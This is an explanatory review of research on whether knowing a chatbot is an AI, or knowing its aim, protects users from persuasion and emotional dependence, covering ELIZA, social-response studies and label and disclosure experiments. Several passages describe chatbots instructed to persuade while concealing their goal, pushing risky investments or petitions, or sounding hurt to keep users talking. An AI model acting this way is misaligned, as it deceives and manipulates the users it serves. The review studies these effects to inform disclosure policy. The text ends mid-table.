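# Users' critical distance from AI chatbots and their susceptibility to emotional influence

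## What is critical distance, and how could it protect a user?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People bring chatbots worries about money, health and loneliness as well as requests for facts. Critical distance is a user's awareness of what a chatbot is and what it is meant to do, and a readiness to question what it says and the feelings it prompts. People often assume that users have this distance almost automatically, because nearly everyone who opens a chatbot knows that no human is typing the replies.

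Written out as an argument, the assumption runs like this:

1. Users know that the chatbot is a machine.
2. People who know they are talking to a machine discount what it says and do not form bonds with it.
3. So chatbots are unlikely to manipulate users or to make them dependent.

The first premise is mostly true of people who open a chatbot on purpose. The argument depends almost entirely on the second, which combines a claim about beliefs with a claim about feelings. Either claim could be false while the other is true. For example, a person might doubt a chatbot's facts and still miss its company. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. Discounting advice weakens its influence but may not eliminate it, and a user who is skeptical of every opinion can still go wrong because of what the chatbot left out.

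### Identity, intent and scepticism

Critical distance has three parts, and a user can have one without the others. The first is knowing the system's identity, meaning that it is an AI. The second is knowing its intent, meaning what its operator has instructed it to achieve and on whose behalf. The third is the behaviour of staying sceptical during the conversation.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on chatbots with hidden aims in which participants were offered everyday questions such as "Should I start investing?" Suppose a user asks a chatbot this question, and the company behind the app has told the model to talk up risky investments. She knows that software is writing the answer, but she doesn't know about the instruction. Nothing in the friendly reply makes her suspicious, and she reads it as she would read a reference book.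 She has the first part of critical distance, because she knows she is talking to software, but she lacks the other parts.

A user can also have some parts of critical distance without the others. A customer may know that a shop's chatbot is there to sell, but stop thinking about that ten minutes into a pleasant chat. Telling users that they are talking to an AI (identity disclosure) is therefore different from telling them what the AI has instructions to achieve (intent disclosure), and neither guarantees that they stay on guard.

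### Persuasion, manipulation and dependence

Persuasion is any change that communication causes in a person's beliefs, attitudes or choices, whether by fair or unfair means. Both a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking and a swindler use persuasion. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by hiding its purpose, bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting a weakness.

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, those features have in common. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) surveys the dispute using an imaginary example in which Irving wants to change Tonya's plans but has no good reasons left to give her. He can exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her doubt her own judgement, nag her, sulk, or make her feel guilty.

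One account defines manipulation as covert influence. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version in 1981, and Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave it an especially influential form in 2019: the manipulator affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. If that is right, critical distance offers almost complete protection against manipulation, because influence stops being manipulative once the target sees it plainly. Noggle objects that a good deal of manipulation happens in full view. A teenager who nags for a new phone conceals nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants. Some philosophers make the weaker claim that only the intent must be covert. Hidden intent may well escape the scrutiny that open intent would provoke, but nagging and peer pressure are difficult cases for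 this version too. Noggle's own "Mistake Account", from 2025, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, whether a faulty belief, an unwarranted emotion or a choice against the person's own better judgement.

The disagreement applies directly to chatbots. Telling a user about a chatbot's hidden sales target ends the concealment. But when a chatbot sounds hurt every time the user says goodbye, the user can understand exactly what is happening and still feel pressure to stay.

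It is also unclear whether software can manipulate anyone, since manipulation seems to require an intention. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whatever holds people's attention. It might settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a human had chosen them, although no designer did. Some philosophers would call this manipulation only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk would call it manipulation in the full sense whenever the influence operates with no regard for whether it gives people genuine reasons. There may therefore be no secret instruction for a user to find out about. Intent disclosure can reveal what an operator asked for, but it is much less useful against tactics that a system learned because they kept people talking.

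Emotional dependence is a different kind of outcome. A dependent user needs a chatbot for comfort or company so much that they are distressed without it or neglect other parts of their life. Dependence can develop without any manipulation, simply because the chatbot is always available and responds patiently. A user can also be dependent on a chatbot while completely sceptical of what it says about politics or pensions, so evidence about users' beliefs cannot show whether they are emotionally dependent.

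### ELIZA and its users

Doubts about how well knowledge protects people go back to the program often called the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in *ELIZA* (1966). Jeff Shrager explains in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot.

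ELIZA searched the user's typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and fitted the pieces into a template. It could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without understanding what unhappiness is. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose and credits the conversation partner with knowledge and insight, so most of the understanding in the conversation comes from the patient.

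Weizenbaum at first believed that once a program's workings are explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". His secretary became the famous counterexample. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he recalls that she had watched him work on the program over a long period and "knew she was talking to a machine", yet she asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences. By 1976 his view was much darker. David Berry, who compares the two accounts in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), quotes him as saying that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The habit of reading understanding into a computer's output is now called the Eliza effect.

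The anecdote does not support so strong a conclusion. The secretary may have seen the machine clearly and simply disliked having her employer watch her type. ELIZA's users also had instructions to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to step out of the role, so some of their involvement was acting. Weizenbaum also thought that a user would not defend the illusion of being understood "against all odds". The illusion collapses when a person has to invent too many excuses for odd replies, so ELIZA's blunders restored some distance without anyone's help. Current chatbots blunder in this way far less often, so their users get fewer such reminders.

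### Are computers social actors?

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University ran experiments on this question and argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, an idea known as "computers are social actors". According to the summary in *Talking body*, participants thought better of a computer when the experimenters labelled it a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to machines. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, add that the effects appeared even when people explicitly denied that computers warranted such treatment. This counts against the assumption, because it suggests that knowing about the machine does little to stop the social reaction.

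An experiment published in 1994 tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer showed each participant facts about American culture, gave them a test and then praised its own teaching. Half of the 20 participants then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and half on an identical machine in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if people were reluctant to criticise a computer while using it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

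In an experiment with random assignment, chance decides who gets which treatment. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the treatment caused it. (Heyselaar's assignment was "pseudo-random", a close approximation.) An effect size measures how large the difference is. The common measure, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 1994 result works out to a d of about 1.6, which is very large, while Heyselaar's was −0.03, which is close to zero.

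A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. With only 20 people, the 95% interval around the 1994 effect runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.6. With 132 people, the interval around Heyselaar's runs from about −0.4 to 0.3. The replication therefore rules out anything like the original effect, but not a small politeness effect. When an outcome is a share of people rather than an average score, researchers usually report differences in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50% of users is an increase of 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 25%.

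Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Earlier results loosely fit this conclusion. Researchers found the effect with a talking navigation system in 2005 and failed to find it with robots in 2021, but a text chatbot had already failed to produce it in 2003. Age may also matter. Participants in the replication were 23 on average, and *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports no effect among people aged 18 to 29 but still finds one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. As an alternative explanation, Heyselaar suggests that people used to cloud storage may assume that two computers share their data, so participants may have been polite to both. Both groups scored about where the polite group scored in 1994, but a comparison across three decades and two countries is weak evidence.

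The failed replication is weak evidence about chatbots because the experimenters deliberately stripped the desktop computer of social signals. It called itself "this computer", never "I", whereas chatbots say "I" and offer sympathy. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the social response will hold for chatbots, partly because they are still new and partly because they send richer signals. Only the argument from novelty gets weaker every year. Telling users that a chatbot is an AI leaves the signals in place, as *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out, although it may change how users interpret them.

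### Why some people see more of a human in the machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. It goes further than being polite to a computer, which a person can do without believing the computer has any of these qualities. *On seeing human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes that people anthropomorphise more when their knowledge of humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the case, when they want to explain and predict what the thing will do, and when they want social contact.

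Chatbots suit all three because they use language, their replies are hard to predict, and they are available at any hour. If the theory is right, critical distance depends partly on circumstances, so the same person could have much less of it on a lonely evening than at work.

Studies support the claim about social contact, with some complications. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reviews studies in which participants who were made to feel lonely reported more belief in agents such as God or angels, while those reminded of their social ties anthropomorphised less. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* found that, among 217 adults, lonelier people anthropomorphised more, as the theory predicts, but unexpectedly so did people with more social ties.

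Studies can show what loneliness causes by inducing it, but much of the evidence on chatbots comes from studies that only measure it. Fabes and colleagues, for instance, cite a correlation between loneliness and emotional connection to chatbots. If heavy users turn out to be lonelier than light users, the correlation alone can't show whether lonely people seek out chatbots, whether long hours with a chatbot crowd out friends and leave people lonelier, or whether something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, produced both the loneliness and the free evenings.

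### Persuasion knowledge

The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. It concerns what people think a persuader is trying to do, whereas theories of social response and anthropomorphism concern what they take a machine to be. Persuasion knowledge is a person's recognition that someone is trying to persuade them, and of the means used. Consumers develop it through a lifetime of advertisements and sales pitches. Once they recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently. For example, they may see a car salesman's compliment as part of the sale rather than just a pleasant remark. They can then discount it, argue back, leave, or decide that they want the car anyway.

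This is probably the best theoretical argument that critical distance works, but the protection it describes comes from knowing the chatbot's intent. Users who are told "you are talking to an AI" learn nothing about its motive, and they might even become less suspicious if they think a machine has nothing to sell. The woman who asked about investing would benefit more from learning who profits from the advice than from another reminder that software wrote it.

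In Friestad and Wright's model, recognising a persuasion tactic also depends on experience. People have had decades to learn the tactics of television advertising, but much less time to learn those of a chatbot that adapts to every reply. The model is also about persuasion, and a user who grows fond of a chatbot that is not trying to persuade them has no tactic to recognise.

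## Does knowing that a chatbot is an AI make its arguments less persuasive?

Persuasion knowledge concerns a persuader's motives, but an "AI-generated" label only identifies the author. Researchers can test whether that is enough to change people's responses by showing everyone the same text and telling some that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. Any difference in response between the two groups is a label effect. The answer matters for policy because the European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content.

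### Two experiments that found no label effect

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Participants rated how far they agreed with a policy claim, read a message of about 100 words supporting it, and then rated their agreement again. The four claims were that geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider, that importing drugs threatens safety controls and the domestic industry, that colleges should pay their athletes salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers chose subjects that people rarely discuss because opinions on them are easier to change. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told a random third of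 participants that an expert AI model wrote the message and another third that a human policy expert did. The rest saw no author label.

Gallegos and colleagues found that support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The rise was 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison between the AI label and no label is more relevant to a labelling law, and its result is also clearer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Compared with the human expert label, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by up to 2.9 points. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, the gap between these two labels grew to 1.8 points, just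 short of statistical significance.

Disbelief can't explain much of the lack of a label effect, because 92.0% of the people who saw a label believed it. The researchers also found no label effect in particular groups when they looked at education, political party, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI. Older participants, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. The sample was fairly young, with an average age of 40, and came from an online panel whose members see a lot of AI-written text.

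The 9.74-point shift may be too high. Everyone read a persuasive message, and the second questionnaire reminded people of their first answer, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. That would inflate the shift equally in all three groups, so it wouldn't affect the comparison between labels.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in how persuasive GPT-4o was when it was introduced as an AI tool or as an "expert". They asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds of chat. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. The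 researchers separately varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a neutral or a human-like conversational tone, and this made no significant difference either.

Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data. It favoured a model with no effect of source or tone by more than 500,000 to 1. The alternative model combined the source, the tone and all their interactions, so the figure does not give the odds against a label effect alone.

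The "expert" was also only implied to be human. When asked an open question at the end, 45% of the expert group described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% versus 42.7%), but the finding held even when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

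In a later chatbot experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an AI label also did not reduce persuasion. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, although 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it.

### Studies that found a penalty

Much of the earlier literature, however, finds that people are more sceptical of content openly written by AI. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common finding in their survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*. Some of the evidence comes from much weaker systems than today's.

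Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, built a chatbot that asked 790 people to give part of their $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. Beside every message, some participants saw the name "Jessie" and others saw "Jessie (bot)". Of those who saw "(bot)", 36.1% thought Jessie was human, slightly more than the 34.3% of those who saw only the name. People who thought they were talking to a human were more likely to donate. Among participants who believed the identity on the screen, the "(bot)" label lowered donations.

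This difference doesn't establish that believing Jessie was a bot made people less likely to donate, because the names were randomly assigned but the beliefs were not. A warm, fluent conversation may both convince someone that Jessie is human and make them want to give money. The people least likely to donate were those who saw the plain name "Jessie" and suspected a bot, perhaps because they felt deceived.

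*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier study in which GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote appeals for COVID-19 vaccination. People rated the AI's messages as more persuasive than human-written ones, but rated messages lower when they carried an AI label. Teigen and colleagues also found that an AI label lowered persuasiveness in their own study of 199 people in the UK. They used arguments by GPT-4 about health, finance and politics, including one for an imaginary stomach drug called Celunova. The health arguments scored 56 out of 100 for persuasiveness under an AI label, 71 when attributed to an average citizen and 77 when attributed to a doctor.

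The strongest evidence that knowing a chatbot is an AI makes it less persuasive comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people in the US and UK who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a related conspiracy theory. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them for three rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would help, since people might find a machine neutral and feel less embarrassed about backing down.

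However, the researchers removed 87 people from the human group because they doubted that their partner was human, which left 182. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would reduce the group's average fall from 13 points to about 9, much closer to the AI group's 7. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and the excluded people had similar starting beliefs, ages and education to those who stayed. Still, people who see through a deception may well be harder to persuade in general, so the true effect of the label is probably smaller than the published one.

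### Why do the results disagree?

*Artificial Influence?* reports an experiment that helps to separate the explanations. In it, 1,690 Americans with a false or unsupported belief talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Some knew that it was ChatGPT, while others thought they were talking to an expert or to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. People became less certain of their beliefs in all three groups. The supposed expert was more persuasive than the supposed fellow respondent, but ChatGPT under its own name was no more persuasive than the fellow respondent.

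| Study | Format | What the researchers measured | AI label compared with | Penalty for the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Dialogue | Donations | A name without "(bot)" | Among people who believed the label |
| Teigen and colleagues | Written argument | Predicted effect on a fictional person | Citizen or professional | In most comparisons |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Written argument | Change in own opinion | Policy expert or no label | None found |
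| Boissin and colleagues | Dialogue | Change in own belief | "Expert" | None found |
| *Artificial Influence?* | Dialogue | Change in own certainty | Expert or fellow respondent | Against the expert only |
| Ballot and colleagues | Dialogue | Change in own belief | Student, journalist or trainee | About 6 points |

The difference between written messages and dialogue explains little, since both formats appear among the studies with a penalty and among those without one.

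The choice of measure explains much more. Teigen and colleagues asked participants how likely a fictional man named Robert was to take Celunova after seeing the argument, not whether they would take it themselves. A participant could easily think that Robert would distrust an AI, yet be persuaded by the same argument herself. Other studies in the survey by Noels and colleagues show a similar gap between how people judge a source and whether they use what it provides. In one, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought less of the author's competence but were just as willing to follow or share the advice. Ratings do not always show a penalty, though. Gallegos and colleagues also asked how accurate their messages were and found no significant difference between labels. Ballot and colleagues measured people's own beliefs, so their result needs another explanation.

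Expertise may matter when people have to take an answer on trust. Readers can weigh the reasons in an argument, but legal or medical advice often requires them to rely on the adviser. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know which was which. The "expert" in *Artificial Influence?* did better, which fits this account. Gallegos and colleagues also called their AI an expert, and they acknowledge that the word could have hidden a penalty for being an AI. Teigen and colleagues tested this directly and found that calling an AI an expert made no significant difference on any of their three topics. Expertise does not explain Ballot and colleagues' result either, because students and trainees are not authorities on vaccines.

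Better models might lose less persuasiveness when labeled as AI, since a strong argument depends less on its author's reputation. Jessie relied largely on stored sentences and sometimes repeated its requests after people had answered. But Ballot and colleagues found a larger label effect than Boissin and colleagues did, despite using a newer model. They suggest that people have grown warier of AI, and that source matters more when the subject is their own health. Their participants did see the AI as less neutral than the supposed human. General wariness can't fully explain the larger effect, because the AI label made no meaningful difference in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published the same month.

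Much of the dispute therefore comes from confusing how people judge a message with whether it changes their minds. Distrust of AI on sensitive subjects is a plausible but unproven explanation for the smaller disagreement that remains.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether chatbots could also get people to act, which takes more commitment than moving a slider in a survey. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who were paid to talk to an AI. The researchers instructed the models to persuade each person to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The causes included electoral reform, the welfare of pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. To sign, people had to enter their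 name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on money were smaller but still clear. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation an extra £0.08 from their bonus, and they were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity. In the second, the share who directed a small charity payment to the organisation rose by 6.1 points.

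Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary whether the chatbot was labeled as an AI, so their results can't show whether people would have signed even more readily for a human. They do show that people who had agreed to talk to an AI could still be moved to act. The researchers caution that the actions were fairly easy, and that it may be hard to get people to spend seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot outside a paid study.

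They also found that the best way to change opinions was not the best way to get signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine every technique raised signing by 23.7 points. Across versions of the conversation, effects on opinions and on signing had almost no correlation. This is limited evidence, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, too few for even a correlation of 0.6 to reach significance.

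The effects also appeared in different people, with opinions changing mainly among those who did not already support the petition and signing rising mainly among those who did. A supporter already agrees with the petition, so she can be persuaded to sign without changing her opinion. This leaves a gap in the evidence on labels, because Gallegos and colleagues and Boissin and colleagues measured opinions. An AI label that has no effect on opinions could still make someone hesitate before signing or donating. Shi and colleagues measured real donations, but with a far cruder chatbot and a label that a third of people disbelieved.

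### Why people can notice the label and still be persuaded

An identity label may give people no new information. People who open a chatbot usually know it is an AI, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that a basic AI disclosure had no significant effect on how people saw the system. But this can't explain the result with written messages. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no author, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the text. The label was therefore new information for many readers, but it still made no detectable difference.

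A better explanation in that case is that a good argument does not depend on who makes it. The message about college athletes cited the $18.9 billion that college sports earned in 2019. If the figure is right, it supports paying the athletes whether a professor or a program cites it. Each message also quoted a named human expert, so readers could trust the expert without trusting the author.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Sound comments received similar ratings whatever their label. Comments with a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation, averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 with no label. The human label made people more lenient toward bad reasoning, while the AI label made little difference compared with no label.

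Personal appeals, unlike factual arguments, depend on who is making them. In one conversation, Jessie wondered what it would do if it "was raising my kids in Syria". A user who knows that Jessie is a program knows it has no kids, so the appeal is much less persuasive. Shi and colleagues found that personal questions, such as whether the user had children, also worked better when people believed they were talking to a human. Telling users that a chatbot is an AI may therefore protect them better against invented experiences than against lists of facts.

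Readers respond to arguments that look good, whether or not they are. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought its author was a human or an AI. Lowering people's general trust in AI-generated information did not significantly weaken the article's influence. A reader can know that an AI wrote a text without knowing which of its claims are false.

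Some people use the fact that a chatbot is an AI as a reason to resist its arguments. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read transcripts of an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive, and one objected that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". If other people find a machine more credible than a person, the two reactions could cancel out, so that labeling a chatbot as an AI has no effect on average. The transcripts can't show whether these participants would have been more open to a human, since a committed believer might have found a different reason to dismiss one.

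Information about a source can weaken its arguments when it gives people a specific reason to doubt them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. The label "AI-generated" neither raises nor removes that suspicion.

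## Does knowing what a chatbot is trying to do make it less persuasive?

If the persuasion knowledge model is right, disclosing a chatbot's aim should protect users better than an AI label does. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared the two in a July 2026 experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The label did not reduce the chatbot's influence, but disclosing the chatbot's intent cut it by about half. In experiments on shopping and investing, however, people followed the chatbot almost as readily, or just as readily, after learning that someone stood to gain.

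### Comparing a label with a full disclosure

The 1,500 participants were adults in the UK. Each person rated one policy, drawn at random from a list of 60, on sliders from 0 to 100. They then chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model, and rated the policy again. Everyone knew the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, without saying that it was trying to persuade them.

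Chance decided what else each person learned:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The label group first had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with an official "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat.
- The intent group saw the same page with several additions: the position the chatbot would argue for, the kinds of evidence it would use, its instructions word for word, and the fact that it had orders to hide its goal. Their banner added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion".

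The server running the chatbot had no record of what each participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure. Any difference between the groups must have started with the participants.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the label group and 6.3 in the intent group. The intent disclosure therefore reduced the shift by 6.8 points, or 52%, compared with the label alone, and by 6.3 points, or half, compared with no disclosure. The 95% confidence interval for the first comparison runs from 4.4 to 9.3 points, so the true reduction was probably between a third and seven tenths of the shift. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

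A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real if the experiment was too small to detect it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test on the label's effect. Before collecting any data, they decided that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. Two separate tests then ruled out that the label lowered persuasion by 3.7 points or more, or raised it by that much. Each test allows a 5% risk of error, which corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. That interval runs from 2.0 points less persuasion to 2.1 points more. Even a 2.0-point reduction would be less than a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

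Hardly anyone needed the label to know they were talking to an AI. When the researchers asked people afterwards who they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of every group chose "AI chatbot". That includes the control group, who saw no AI label, though almost 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing one.

### How people used the information

People in the intent group agreed more strongly that their partner had been trying to influence them, scoring 0.71 points higher than the label group on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge. They also reported 0.49 points more counterarguing, such as looking for flaws in the chatbot's case or thinking of contrary facts. In the chats, 15.5% of the intent group typed a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of the label group. The intent group found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier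 and did not cut the conversation short.

This result is largely what Friestad and Wright's model predicts. It doesn't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift, because participants answered the questions about counterarguing after they had rated the policy for the second time. Those who ended up unconvinced might remember arguing more than they did. Some participants may also have reported less change than they felt because they didn't want to admit that a chatbot had persuaded them after announcing its plan.

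Even without any disclosure, people scored about 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge, which is above the midpoint. They knew that a campaign was behind the chat, and many had apparently inferred that it was trying to persuade them. The disclosure must therefore have done more than reveal that a motive existed. It may have turned a vague suspicion into a certainty, or the details may have mattered. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the intent group was told the goal, the method, the instructions and the order to conceal them all together. The order to conceal may well have accounted for much of the effect. Learning that a chatbot has orders to deceive you is more alarming than learning that a campaign would like your support, and a campaign that was open about its aims would have no such order to disclose.

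About half of the persuasive effect remained after people were told what the chatbot was trying to do. One reason is that not everyone took in the disclosure. Only 79.1% of the intent group could recall it correctly, and it reduced persuasion by an estimated 8.6 points among those who did. Another likely reason is that the chatbot made factual claims, with a median of seven checkable ones per conversation. Knowing the chatbot's goal gives people good reason to suspect that it left out other facts, but doesn't show that any of its claims are false. Some of the remaining shift may therefore be a reasonable response to new information.

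The reduction might be smaller in everyday use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may stop paying attention to such disclosures after seeing them many times. They also chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier study, and they tested one model with one style of argument.

In another respect the experiment may understate what disclosure does, because participants had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas a voter at home can close the window. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK judged descriptions of campaign outreach on issues they cared about. They found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable than informational outreach, saw it as more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, and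 trusted the organisation behind it less. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom.

Those reactions give campaigns a motive to disclose as little as possible. Operators write their own intent disclosures and may not be honest in them, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Warnings about bias and warnings about persuasion

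A warning can weaken a chatbot's influence without revealing its real instructions. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), mentioned earlier, shows this in a study of 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that mainstream economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, spent three rounds trying to persuade each person of the economists' view.

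Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that they are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. One of these also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman has given money to both sides, so the researchers could truthfully tell Republicans about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

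Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning. It fell by 0.93 points among those who read the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 among those who read the longer one, so these warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The general warning made no detectable difference. The share of people who completely abandoned their view was 34.4% with no warning and 22.1% with the longer partisan warning.

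DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare the transcripts, and found that people who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive. This resembles the counterarguing in the British experiment, but here ChatGPT was making a truthful case for the expert view, so the warning helped people hold on to a mistake. Resisting a chatbot protects users only when the chatbot is wrong or one-sided, and a warning about its politics doesn't help them tell when it is.

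Although the general warning failed, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a disclosure can help protect people against persuasion without saying which way the chatbot leans. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, chatbots tried to shift people's political opinions, usually away from the side they had started on. Some participants first read a short general warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue.

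Across both experiments, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The average reduction was about 2 points out of 100, much smaller than in the British experiment. The percentage and point averages suggest rather different effect sizes because the chatbots' effect without warnings varied widely between topics. People's trust in generative AI in general did not fall significantly.

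In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told a third group exactly which position the chatbot would push. This group's opinions moved 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who got only the general warning. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two warnings. With only about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from naming the position, but it showed no sign of a large one.

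### Sponsored books

People may be most familiar with disclosure of persuasive intent in commercial settings, where they have seen "Sponsored" labels for years. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

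| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
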